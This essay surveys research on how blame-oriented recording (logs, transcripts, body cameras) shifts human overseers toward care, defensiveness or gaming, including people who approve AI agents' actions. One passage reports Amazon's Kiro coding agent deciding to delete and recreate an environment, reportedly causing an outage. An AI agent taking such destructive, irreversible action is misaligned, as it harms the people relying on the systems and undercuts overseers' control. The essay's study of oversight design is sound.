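# How blame-oriented recording changes the behaviour of people who oversee automated systems

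## What is blame-oriented recording, and how could it change an overseer's behaviour?

Many automated systems have an overseer, a person whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop what the system does. With AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps of a task by themselves, the overseer is often the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who pursue their own goal while also answering the agent's requests for permission. Those answers leave an oversight record, the stored trace of what the overseer saw, did and gave as a reason. Such records are becoming a normal part of agent products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds several companies converging on agents that pause before a consequential step and resume only on an "explicit, recorded decision". Recording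 is blame-oriented when people expect it to be used to find and punish the individual at fault.

In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer at an online shop has an agent working on the live database. The agent asks to run a clean-up script, the engineer approves, and the script deletes a table that customers' orders depend on. The site is down for the afternoon. A manager then opens the log and finds that the engineer approved the script four seconds after the agent asked.

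The engineer may have approved the request in four seconds out of carelessness, but they may also have read the agent's plan ten minutes earlier, or this may have been the two-hundredth request of the day. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of prompts stop paying close attention to them. The prompt may also have been useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and classed 31 as cases of uninformative approval, where the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Looking at that prompt for longer would not have helped much, and a manager cannot tell this from a log that records only the time and the click.

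Something similar happened at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, relaying the Financial Times, describes engineers who let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes, and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region. The same statement presents incident reviews as a way to learn and lists mandatory peer review for access to live systems among the new safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as blaming a later disruption to its retail site on "an engineer following inaccurate advice" that an agent had inferred from an outdated wiki. Amazon also wrote that its own systems had let a user error spread further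 than it should have in that incident. An engineer's mistake and a failure of the company's systems can both explain the same event, but the explanation engineers expect to hear after the next outage is likely to affect how they approve things now.

### Capture, review, feedback and sanction

People use "recording" to mean four things that don't always happen together. Capture is storing the event, and review is somebody looking at what was stored. Feedback is telling the person recorded how the work went. Sanction is a penalty such as a reprimand, a dismissal or a lawsuit. An audit trail, which is an automatic, time-stamped log of who opened, changed or approved what, is only capture until someone reads it.

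Recordings often go unreviewed. ProPublica reported in 2024 that police departments store most of their body-camera video without anyone seeing it. Axon, the largest American supplier, held more than 100 petabytes of footage by then. Feedback can also come without a human reviewer. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (2017) put recorders in 315 commercial vehicles and compared feedback from warning lights in the cab with coaching by a supervisor who used video of the driving. This design separates the effect of the coaching from the effect of the recorder. Studies that compare only "cameras" with "no cameras" usually can't do this, so the reader has to find out which of the four things the recorded group got.

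What is captured also depends on activation discretion, which is the recorded person's power to decide when recording starts and stops. An officer who turns on a body camera by hand has a good deal of it, while an engineer whose approvals the software logs automatically has almost none.

Recording is learning-oriented when rules or design limit its use to feedback and improvement. The same hardware can be used with or without such limits. ProPublica found that Philadelphia police policy expressly bars disciplining officers on the basis of spot-check reviews of video, so an officer there can have less to fear from a random check than an officer wearing the same camera elsewhere. Hans Menos, who formerly headed the city's civilian oversight body, argued that restricting supervisors like this was worse than not requiring them to use the video at all. His objection applies to every learning-oriented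 scheme, because protection that encourages candour can also shelter people who ought to face discipline.

Whether recording is blame-oriented should be judged by how staff expect the records to be used, because staff act before anyone reviews them. If the written policy promises learning but staff have watched a colleague lose a job over a log entry, they will reasonably treat the recording as blame-oriented. Leaving the purpose unstated may not help either. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no association between monitoring without an explicit purpose and better performance. That finding is correlational across studies, and employers who state a purpose may also differ from others in other ways.

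A record kept for "oversight" can end up as a list of people to hold responsible, even if nobody intends it to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent whose human reviewer handled three hundred proposals a day and approved some wrongful account freezes. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. The work applies Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to such a reviewer, meaning a person placed in the chain to absorb responsibility for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. It concludes that a design which relies on this reviewer is built for blame rather than control, and that the approvals are evidence against the design. This argument is legal and ethical, and the work does not measure how such reviewers behave.

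Sanctions also differ in what they are based on. Under process accountability, a person has to justify how they made a decision, while under outcome accountability, others judge them only by how it turned out. The manager in the opening case opened the log because the table was gone. If the script had been harmless, no one would have commented on the four seconds. This is outcome accountability, even though the evidence against the engineer concerns process. The distinction is central to the experiments on accountability discussed next.

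### More care, defensive behaviour and gaming

An overseer who knows that the record may count against them can respond with more care, checking further to stop more harmful actions without stopping more harmless ones. Much of that care would have to go into resisting automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking other available information. The overseer can also behave defensively, choosing what protects themselves over what serves the task best, for instance by refusing anything unfamiliar or passing it to a superior. Or they can game the record, making it look good without doing what it is meant to show. For example, an engineer can game a log of review times by letting a request sit for a minute while reading e-mail, then approving it.

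These responses are hard to distinguish using a single measure. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the overseer stops 10 harmful and 50 harmless actions before recording begins. Under recording, a more careful overseer might stop 15 harmful actions and the same 50 harmless ones. A defensive overseer might also stop 15 harmful actions, but block 200 harmless ones. An overseer who is gaming the record would still stop 10 harmful and 50 harmless actions, but the average review time in the log would rise from four seconds to forty. A company that counts only accidents would mistake the defensive overseer for a careful one, and if it looked only at its logs, it would make the same mistake about the gaming overseer. Telling the three apart requires an independent count of harms and a count of needless blocks, which few organisations have any reason to collect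 after a week without accidents.

### The threshold model

A small piece of decision theory explains why blame might produce defensiveness even in a conscientious person. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful action through, and *F* the cost of a needless block. Approving costs *pH* on average. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, since it is a mistake only when the action was harmless. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

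*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

With *H* = 100 and *F* = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. An overseer who weighs outcomes as the organisation does should block anything riskier than that and let the rest through.

The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The paper's *B* corresponds to *H* above and its *H* to *F*, so the two expressions are the same.

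If the overseer takes the full blame of 100 for a harm but only 0.5 for a needless block, their threshold for blocking drops from 4.8% to 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%. They will then defensively block any action whose chance of harm falls between those two figures. For example, an action with a 2% chance of harm should go ahead, because the organisation's expected loss is 2 if it is approved and 4.9 if it is blocked. But the overseer's expected blame is 2 for approving it and only 0.49 for blocking it.

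The defensive overseer in the earlier example fits this pattern. After recording began, the overseer stopped 155 more actions than before, of which 5 (3.2%) were harmful. The organisation saved 500 in avoided harm but lost 750 in needless blocks.

Blame-oriented recording can also make an overseer too willing to approve. Suppose the system logs every delay against the overseer's name, while investigators trace only one missed harm in twenty back to the person who approved it. Expected blame for a missed harm is then 5, the same as for a delay, and the overseer minimises expected blame by approving anything with up to a 50% chance of harm.

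| Whose costs | Missed harm | Needless block | Block when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| An overseer blamed mainly for harm | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| An overseer blamed mainly for delay | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The last row may be the more realistic one for people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agent development largely measures success by outcomes such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and a slow approver immediately reduces measured throughput.

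The threshold depends on the ratio of the two penalties. Doubling both doesn't change it, so heavier blame need not make anyone more defensive if both penalties rise in proportion. This changes somewhat once the overseer has a further option, such as calling in a second reviewer. DeKay and Asch (1998), in *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?*, added the physician's own liability to the threshold model and let the physician order a test. Liability alone often widened the range of disease probabilities in which the physician prefers to test, and the range widened further if testing itself lowered the expected liability. Some patients do better because of a defensive test, but in the model expected outcomes worsen for every patient whose care the physician's self-protection changes. An overseer who escalates doubtful requests mainly to have another name on the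 approval is in much the same position as that physician.

The penalty also does not have to be formal. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* derives the same formula by replacing benefits and harms with the regret a doctor anticipates from failing to treat or from treating wrongly. In *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behavior*, Leaver models public-spirited officials who make inefficient decisions to avoid criticism, which keeps interest groups quiet and mistakes out of public view. Leaver's data on American utility regulators were consistent with this account and inconsistent with the rival theory that the industry had captured its regulators.

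The best evidence here for one-sided blame comes from the Los Angeles police. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, studied a 1998 rule that required an internal investigation of every complaint against an officer. Officers made fewer arrests, a habit they called "drive and wave", and arrests per reported crime fell 40% by 2002. Late that year the department let commanders dismiss complaints they thought frivolous, and by 2006 the rate had returned to its old level. The rate saw essentially no change at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and was not under the rule.

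Prendergast's explanation is that suspects complain about force and victims about inaction, and the reform mostly strengthened the suspects' side. An officer who steps in with no intention of using force still risks the encounter getting out of hand or investigators misreading it, whereas an officer who drives past risks little. Without that risk, an officer willing to step in lawfully would have no new reason to stay in the car. The same pressure can deter abuse if officers are also penalised for inaction. Use of force per crime rose 35% after the rule was relaxed, so the stricter rule may have restrained officers somewhat, though officers who make fewer stops also have fewer occasions to use force. This was not a randomised trial, but the reversal in 2002 and the flat figures in the neighbouring area make a general shift in crime an unlikely explanation.

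The model predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that its thresholds are often implausibly far from those doctors use, and that people often violate expected utility theory, on which it is based. The model also assumes that the overseer has some idea of *p*. An overseer who can't tell what a command does has very little idea, and may respond to blame by refusing a whole class of requests, or by continuing to approve them all and hoping nothing goes wrong.

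### Why effort moves to whatever the record measures

Oversight involves more than the single choice between approving and blocking that the threshold model describes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure some duties well and others badly. In its model, a worker has limited attention, so rewarding one duty draws attention away from the others. For example, teachers judged by test scores may neglect curiosity and writing, and factory workers paid by the piece may let quality slip or abuse the machines. The paper also cites a case of gaming in the strict sense, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve her own performance rating.

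An overseer has to answer requests promptly and give reasons, but also understand what each action will do, notice what the agent has left out and stay skilled enough to take over. A log records the first two easily and the rest badly or not at all. If sanctions are based on the log, the model predicts that overseers will give quick answers and tidy reasons but understand the actions less well, even if they are completely honest.

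Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should reward an activity less strongly when the activities competing with it for attention are harder to measure. In some cases a fixed wage with no performance incentive is best, even where good measures of output exist. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest. The argument assumes that the duties compete. If typing a reason makes the engineer stop and think about the script, measuring the reason also improves the judgement, and the argument is much weaker. Whether typing a reason has this effect is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with how many reasons a person has to type in a day.

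Much of the available evidence on recording comes from police officers, truck drivers and surgeons, who mostly do the work themselves rather than oversee machines. A camera or logbook captures their own actions, whereas an overseer mostly watches and may leave no record except a click. Their behaviour under recording is therefore only indirect evidence about overseers, and experiments on people working with automation are needed to test how far it transfers. Not all of those experiments address recording. In *Don't blame me* (2026), for example, 274 participants monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, choosing among six actions each time. The researchers varied whether a support system restricted those choices, and measured how morally responsible the participants felt.

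## When does having to answer for a decision improve it?

Having to answer for a decision can make people think harder about it, but sometimes it only makes them better at defending it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. It also helps if they don't know what the person they answer to wants to hear, and if that person is interested in how they reached the decision. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical and more resistant to bias.

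A log that a manager opens after an outage meets these conditions rather badly. The engineer knows in advance that the log exists, but can easily guess that the manager will wish the engineer had said no. The manager also cares mainly about the outcome.

### Known audiences, unknown audiences and late questions

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the first two conditions on 325 people. Participants wrote down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action, and rated the policies. One group answered confidentially, under a code number. The others signed their names and expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's politics, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or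 conservative. The researchers also varied whether people wrote their thoughts before or after committing to a rating.

People who knew their audience's views shifted their own stated views towards them. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, wrote more complex thoughts and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already committed themselves to a position used their thinking mostly to justify it, which Tetlock and colleagues call "defensive bolstering".

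The experiment measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whether they were right. A participant who said only that capital punishment was barbaric got the lowest score, and one who weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored higher. Neither answer is correct or incorrect. Tetlock's earlier experiments came closer to measuring accuracy. They found that people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident when predicting others' behaviour, and more willing to revise a first impression when later evidence contradicted it.

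Timing matters for any record that requires a reason. An engineer who has to type the reason before approving the script may notice a problem with it, while one who has to give it afterwards will probably write a defence of the approval. This extrapolates from students' political opinions, but the same thing happens with more practical decisions. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

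At work, people usually know a good deal about what their audience wants. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. They first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. When they expected to justify their predictions, research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers, relied more on the research, while creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgement, relied on it less. Expecting to justify their predictions also made staff more confident, whether or not the predictions were accurate, which is a reason not to treat a confident explanation in a log as a sign of good judgement.

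### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process accountability with outcome accountability in three experiments, using tasks such as judging other people's attitudes. Process accountability led people to use more of the information they were given, which improved their judgements only when that information was relevant. Outcome accountability made people's judgements vary more without making them more accurate.

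Noise in an overseer's estimates leads to wrong decisions even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose each of a hundred requests has a 2% chance of harm, and the organisation's threshold for blocking is the 4.8% worked out earlier. An overseer who estimates 2% every time will correctly approve them all, but one whose estimates scatter around 2% and occasionally reach 6% will block a few. The organisation then suffers delays, although the blocked requests are no more dangerous than the others.

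Outcome accountability may have this effect because it gives people a reason to try harder without telling them what to do. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Using more information doesn't always improve a decision either, although experience may help people discard what is useless. When Brown gave the advertising staff research that was a poor guide to consumers' tastes, the accountable ones relied more on their own judgement, apparently because they had read the research closely enough to see that it was weak.

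### The forecasting tournament

The largest experiment described here suggests that process accountability is not the safer choice, contrary to the laboratory evidence. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) argued that earlier studies had mostly used single sessions and stable tasks, which gave people little chance to learn from their results. They ran their own experiment inside a ten-month tournament in 2014 and 2015, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Participants put probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could update their estimates as often as they liked.

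The researchers gave 1,850 forecasters the same 90-minute training, then randomly assigned them to three forms of accountability. The outcome group answered only for accuracy. The process group answered for the quality of their reasoning, and the researchers promised them that bad luck on a question wouldn't lower their score. A hybrid group answered equally for both.

Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of the written justifications. The process group knew roughly how the scoring worked but not exactly which behaviours counted, which would have made the score harder to game.

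Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who puts 75% on the right answer to a two-option question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and one who says 50% scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts and how often reading a justification led someone to change their own forecast.

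| Forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The accuracy gap was modest, roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 59% and a 63% probability on every two-option question. For individual forecasters it was smaller, and on a second measure of accuracy it disappeared over the whole season. The researchers had thought that process accountability might help at first, but individuals in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones.

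This seems to conflict with the idea that judging people by results does nothing but make them anxious and erratic. Given enough results, the outcome group apparently learned things that the guidelines didn't contain. The guidelines weren't bad, since forecasters who reported using them were more accurate in all three groups. But the process group had the strongest incentive to report using them and still did worst. One possible reason, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is that the group put its effort into what the score measured, in this case explaining a forecast well. Its explanations did persuade more readers, and when readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from.

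Some of the difference may come from feedback rather than accountability. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. The process group learned how the questions turned out but didn't see their own accuracy scores until the season ended. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that faster feedback may have favoured the outcome group, and that they tested only one version of each system.

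They also report that forecasters with no accountability at all did much worse, with a score of 0.41. This comparison is weak because those forecasters joined through media coverage, faced fewer entry requirements, used a separate platform and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of feedback might explain the gap. The lack of training probably doesn't, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones.

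How far the result applies to overseers depends mostly on whether they learn how their decisions turned out. The forecasters had more than 130 questions, all of which eventually had clear answers. An overseer who approves a harmful action may hear about it, but one who blocks a harmless action usually never learns that it was harmless. Judging overseers by known outcomes would therefore teach them about only one kind of mistake and push them towards blocking. The stakes were also lower for the forecasters, who risked only poor scores and rankings rather than a reprimand or dismissal.

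It is also unclear how stable the difference between process and outcome accountability is, even on simpler tasks. In the dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga revisits the question with new experiments and asks whether the published effects are robust or depend on factors that researchers don't yet understand well.

### What changed when the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The participants in these experiments knew they were in a study, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, were doing their ordinary jobs when they found out that a record existed. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept written transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to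 publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for everything they said from then on.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what 19 members said in the four years before and the four years after. In the discussion of what to do about interest rates, each member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, and they cited 45% more numbers. This sounds a lot like people reading from prepared texts.

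Some of the change may have other causes. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections, and the economy also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer with more experienced members in the same meetings, reasoning that people still building a reputation have more to gain or lose from a public record.

The newer members reacted differently in the two main parts of the meeting. In the first part, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan said little. The newer members began to cite more numbers and cover a wider range of topics, relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Greenspan opened the second part by setting out the policy he preferred. In that part, relative to the same colleagues, the newer members' questions fell by about half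 the earlier average. They also made about a third fewer statements and kept to a narrower set of topics.

They also became somewhat less likely to use the language of dissent, but this finding is less robust. It loses statistical significance when the software sorts the text into 70 topics instead of 40, and the decline is not clear in a cruder record of dissents that another researcher compiled by reading the transcripts.

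Hansen and colleagues explain both changes by career concerns. The pattern also fits the 1989 experiment quite well. Members prepared their remarks on the economy for a future public whose opinions they could hardly know, but they discussed policy just after the most powerful person in the room had told them what he thought.

Hansen and colleagues think the committee probably gained overall from publication. After 1993, the topics that newer members raised better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, talked about later, which they take as a sign that the extra preparation outweighed the conformity. But a member who sticks to whatever everyone is about to discuss will also look influential on this measure, and the study doesn't assess whether interest-rate decisions got better. It is safer to conclude that publication produced both more preparation and less open discussion.

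A public record can also move the real discussion into private. Greenspan sometimes met the Washington-based governors one by one before a meeting, and nobody transcribed those conversations. These private meetings probably don't explain the main results, which became stronger when the researchers excluded the governors from the analysis.

### How common are defensive decisions at work?

Committee members who ask fewer questions may be protecting themselves, but a transcript can't show what they would have preferred to do. In a survey reported in *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration directly how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said half or more of their decisions were defensive.

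These figures could be too low or too high. People may not like to admit to such decisions, and superiors who feared bad results may not have passed the invitation on to their staff, so Artinger and colleagues regard their estimate as conservative. But the question began by telling managers that such decisions are common in organisations, which makes it easier to report a few. "A defensive component" could also cover anything from a small precaution to a serious failure of duty.

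Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team dealt constructively with failure. The scale for this included questions about whether the team's first reaction to an error was to look for the person responsible, and whether someone who made an error would be wise to hide it. The correlation was −0.31, so differences between teams on this scale account for about a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions. The association is real but not large, and it could run in either direction, since managers who decide defensively may also be more likely to see their teams as hostile.

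About a third of the examples that managers gave concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and another fifth concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior employee whom they expected to harm the team, to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Most of the examples didn't involve formal punishment, and most managers didn't see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively. A rule against using oversight records for discipline would therefore remove only some of the pressure, since an overseer may still approve a doubtful request to avoid an argument with the colleague who wants it done.

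Such decisions are easy to miss because organisations mostly look for other kinds of misconduct. Battini and Decarolis note in *Defensive Administration* that a substantial part of administrative law guards against officials who serve a particular interest instead of the public. An official who does nothing, or picks a worse option out of fear of personal loss, also fails the public, but usually without breaking a rule that anyone checks.

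There is some experimental evidence that team climate causes defensive decisions. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave 315 managers in a large organisation scenarios that varied in how safe it was to take interpersonal risks in a team and how authentic its leader was. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were low. An authentic leader compensated for a lack of safety, but made no difference where the team was already safe. The researchers' first estimate is that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities. The experiment supports a causal claim about what managers choose in a scenario, where a bad choice has no consequences for them. In a real job, they would also have to believe that the team would stay safe after something went wrong.

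## Do body cameras make police officers more restrained or less active?

On average, body cameras don't seem to make police officers much more restrained or much less active, though each effect has appeared in particular places. Officers wear the cameras on their uniforms to film encounters with the public, and the footage can later support a complaint, a disciplinary case or a prosecution. Unlike the managers in Artinger and colleagues' scenarios, an officer on camera can lose their job over a bad choice. Researchers have also assigned cameras by lottery to thousands of officers, and these trials form the largest body of randomised evidence on recording people at work.

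### From Rialto to the averages

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) describes the first randomised trial, which took place in Rialto, a Californian city with 54 frontline officers. For a year, the researchers assigned nearly 1,000 shifts to cameras or no cameras. Officers on camera shifts were to film every encounter with the public. They used force about half as often as on the other shifts, and complaints against the department fell by about 90%.

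The complaints figure is weaker evidence than the force figure because it compares the trial year with the year before, and anything else that changed in Rialto could have contributed. The force figure compares shifts with and without cameras in the same year. But the same officers worked both kinds of shift, and some may have carried habits from the camera shifts into the others, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

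Ariel and colleagues then ran ten trials in eight police departments, with 2,122 officers, and found that cameras had no average effect on the use of force. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016) reports a difference of *d* = 0.021, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Assaults on officers rose on camera shifts, by *d* = 0.176. Ariel's team has suggested that some officers became too self-conscious to take control of a situation, which would be defensive behaviour that put them in physical danger. Officers may also be more willing to report an assault when there is footage of it.

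The largest trial of its time had similar results. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and followed both groups for at least seven months in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year (standard error 87). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. They also estimated 57 more complaints and 128 fewer arrests for disorderly conduct per 1,000 officers, but neither figure differs reliably from zero.

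Yokum and colleagues considered whether bystanders' phones and security cameras had already changed officers' behaviour as much as body cameras could. They looked separately at force used at night, when fewer other cameras are running, and again found no effect. Officers may also have stopped noticing their body cameras after a while.

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies, two-thirds of them randomised, in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*. The table shows how each outcome changed for officers with cameras, relative to those without.

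| Outcome | Number of estimates | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on officers and resistance | 15 | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers start themselves | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |
| Street interviews and searches | 4 | −12.0% | −37.5% to +24.0% |

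Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant. The table has little evidence that cameras generally make officers passive. If anything, officers started slightly more activity themselves. But results for most outcomes other than complaints and assaults varied between places by more than chance would explain, so a department can't assume it will get the average result.

A more recent review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), reached much the same conclusion about police use of force. It combined 18 American studies of attempts to reduce force, ten of them about cameras. Force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower after the reforms, but neither change was statistically significant. The only significant reduction, 31% across both outcomes, came from two camera trials in Las Vegas and Orlando, where the participating officers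 had volunteered.

Both trials randomly assigned cameras among volunteers, so the reduction doesn't simply reflect better officers volunteering. But volunteers may switch their cameras on more reliably than other officers, or respond more to being filmed. Both trials also date from the early years of cameras, when officers may have expected closer scrutiny than supervisors could deliver. Studies with mandatory participation found an average reduction of 8%, but the difference between 8% and 31% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that volunteering matters. If volunteering does matter, oversight records may be less effective, since few overseers volunteer to have their approvals logged.

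### Does it matter who switches the camera on?

The ten trials showed no average effect on force because it fell at some sites and rose at others. Ariel and colleagues had planned to test whether officers' discretion over when to record explained the difference. Their protocol required officers to start recording as soon as they left the car, continue until the situation was stable or the suspect was in custody, and tell people about the camera. Some departments let officers decide when to record anyway. The researchers sorted the sites using what the departments told them and the footage stored on the cameras. They counted a breach if a camera shift had no footage or a control shift had even one minute of it.

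| Who decided when to record | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol, throughout | 3 | 37% lower |
| Officers, on camera shifts only | 3 | 71% higher |
| Officers, on both kinds of shift | 4 | No clear difference |

Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers with discretion over recording turn their cameras on when a situation is already escalating, and that doing so in the middle of an argument may provoke the suspect further. Only provocation could raise the total amount of reported force, because the comparison covers all reported force on camera shifts, filmed or not, and filming an encounter that would have turned violent anyway doesn't add to it.

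This finding is the main evidence for not letting officers decide when to record, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. Two of the three sites that followed the protocol throughout had only 22 and 23 officers, and together they made 580 arrests during the trial. The researchers randomised cameras within each site, but not which departments followed the protocol. A department whose officers follow a camera rule strictly probably supervises them closely in other ways too, and the cameras might work because of that supervision.

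Another problem is that Ariel and colleagues measured force as incidents per arrest, to make large and small departments comparable. This rate can rise when officers make fewer arrests, even if they use force no more often. Suppose officers make 100 arrests and use force in 10 of them. If cameras discourage 20 of the arrests made without force and change nothing else, the rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, a 25% increase.

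Other trials don't fit the theory especially well. Washington's policy told officers to record as soon as they received a call. Officers with cameras largely complied, uploading about 665 videos each per year, but their use of force didn't fall. Lum and colleagues report that, across all their studies, strict limits on discretion may be associated with less force. However, their data include the same ten sites, and they advise caution because the groups are small.

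Even if body cameras reliably reduced police use of force by 37%, we could infer little from that about how much more careful automatic logging makes an overseer. A police camera may reduce force by making the suspect behave with more restraint, and there is no suspect to influence when software logs an engineer's click.

### Rio de Janeiro: fewer searches and fewer answers to calls for help

Officers can avoid being recorded without switching the camera off if they can avoid the encounter. The clearest evidence comes from Rocinha, a favela in Rio de Janeiro with about 120,000 residents, where police and drug traffickers fought armed battles. One police commander there warned that making officers wear cameras would "stop them from doing their job". Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023), in *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, tested cameras there for a year from December 2015, assigning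 them by unit and shift, and analysed 11,386 shifts.

Officers failed to record half of the incidents they registered, and they used the cameras for an average of only 1.4 minutes an hour. Magaloni and colleagues therefore used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares shifts by whether they were assigned a camera, regardless of how officers used it. Comparing only the shifts with footage would have mixed the effect of cameras with differences between officers who like to record and those who don't.

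| Type of registered incident | Change on shifts with a camera | Incidents in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-searches and other encounters that officers started | −39% | 252 |
| Calls dispatched by the operations centre | −43% | 298 |
| Requests for help in the street | −60% | 81 |

The fall in stop-and-searches may well have been good for residents, who told the researchers that officers slapped them and pulled their hair. But greater restraint gives an officer no reason to ignore a robbery victim, so the fall in responses to calls and requests looks more like defensive behaviour, as in Los Angeles, where officers drove past trouble to avoid complaints. The size of this fall is uncertain. For street requests, the standard error is consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to more than 80%.

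Magaloni and colleagues argue that officers avoided incidents because they had to record each one. One officer said, "Nobody is obligated to generate proof against themselves." Officers also believed that the high command had singled them out for scrutiny. But hardly anyone watched the footage, and only 9% of surveyed officers had received a warning for not using their cameras. Officers also didn't know which behaviour their superiors wanted to reward or punish. So a recording scheme can change behaviour through what people expect from it, even when almost nobody reviews the recordings.

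Part of the fall may instead reflect unreported incidents, because the trial counted only those that officers registered. From May 2016, a new order required officers with cameras to film every incident they reported, so an officer who had left the camera off had a reason not to file a report. If the officer had still done the work, such as breaking up a fight, the missing report would be gaming rather than withdrawal. Underreporting seems less likely for dispatched calls, since the operations centre already knew about them.

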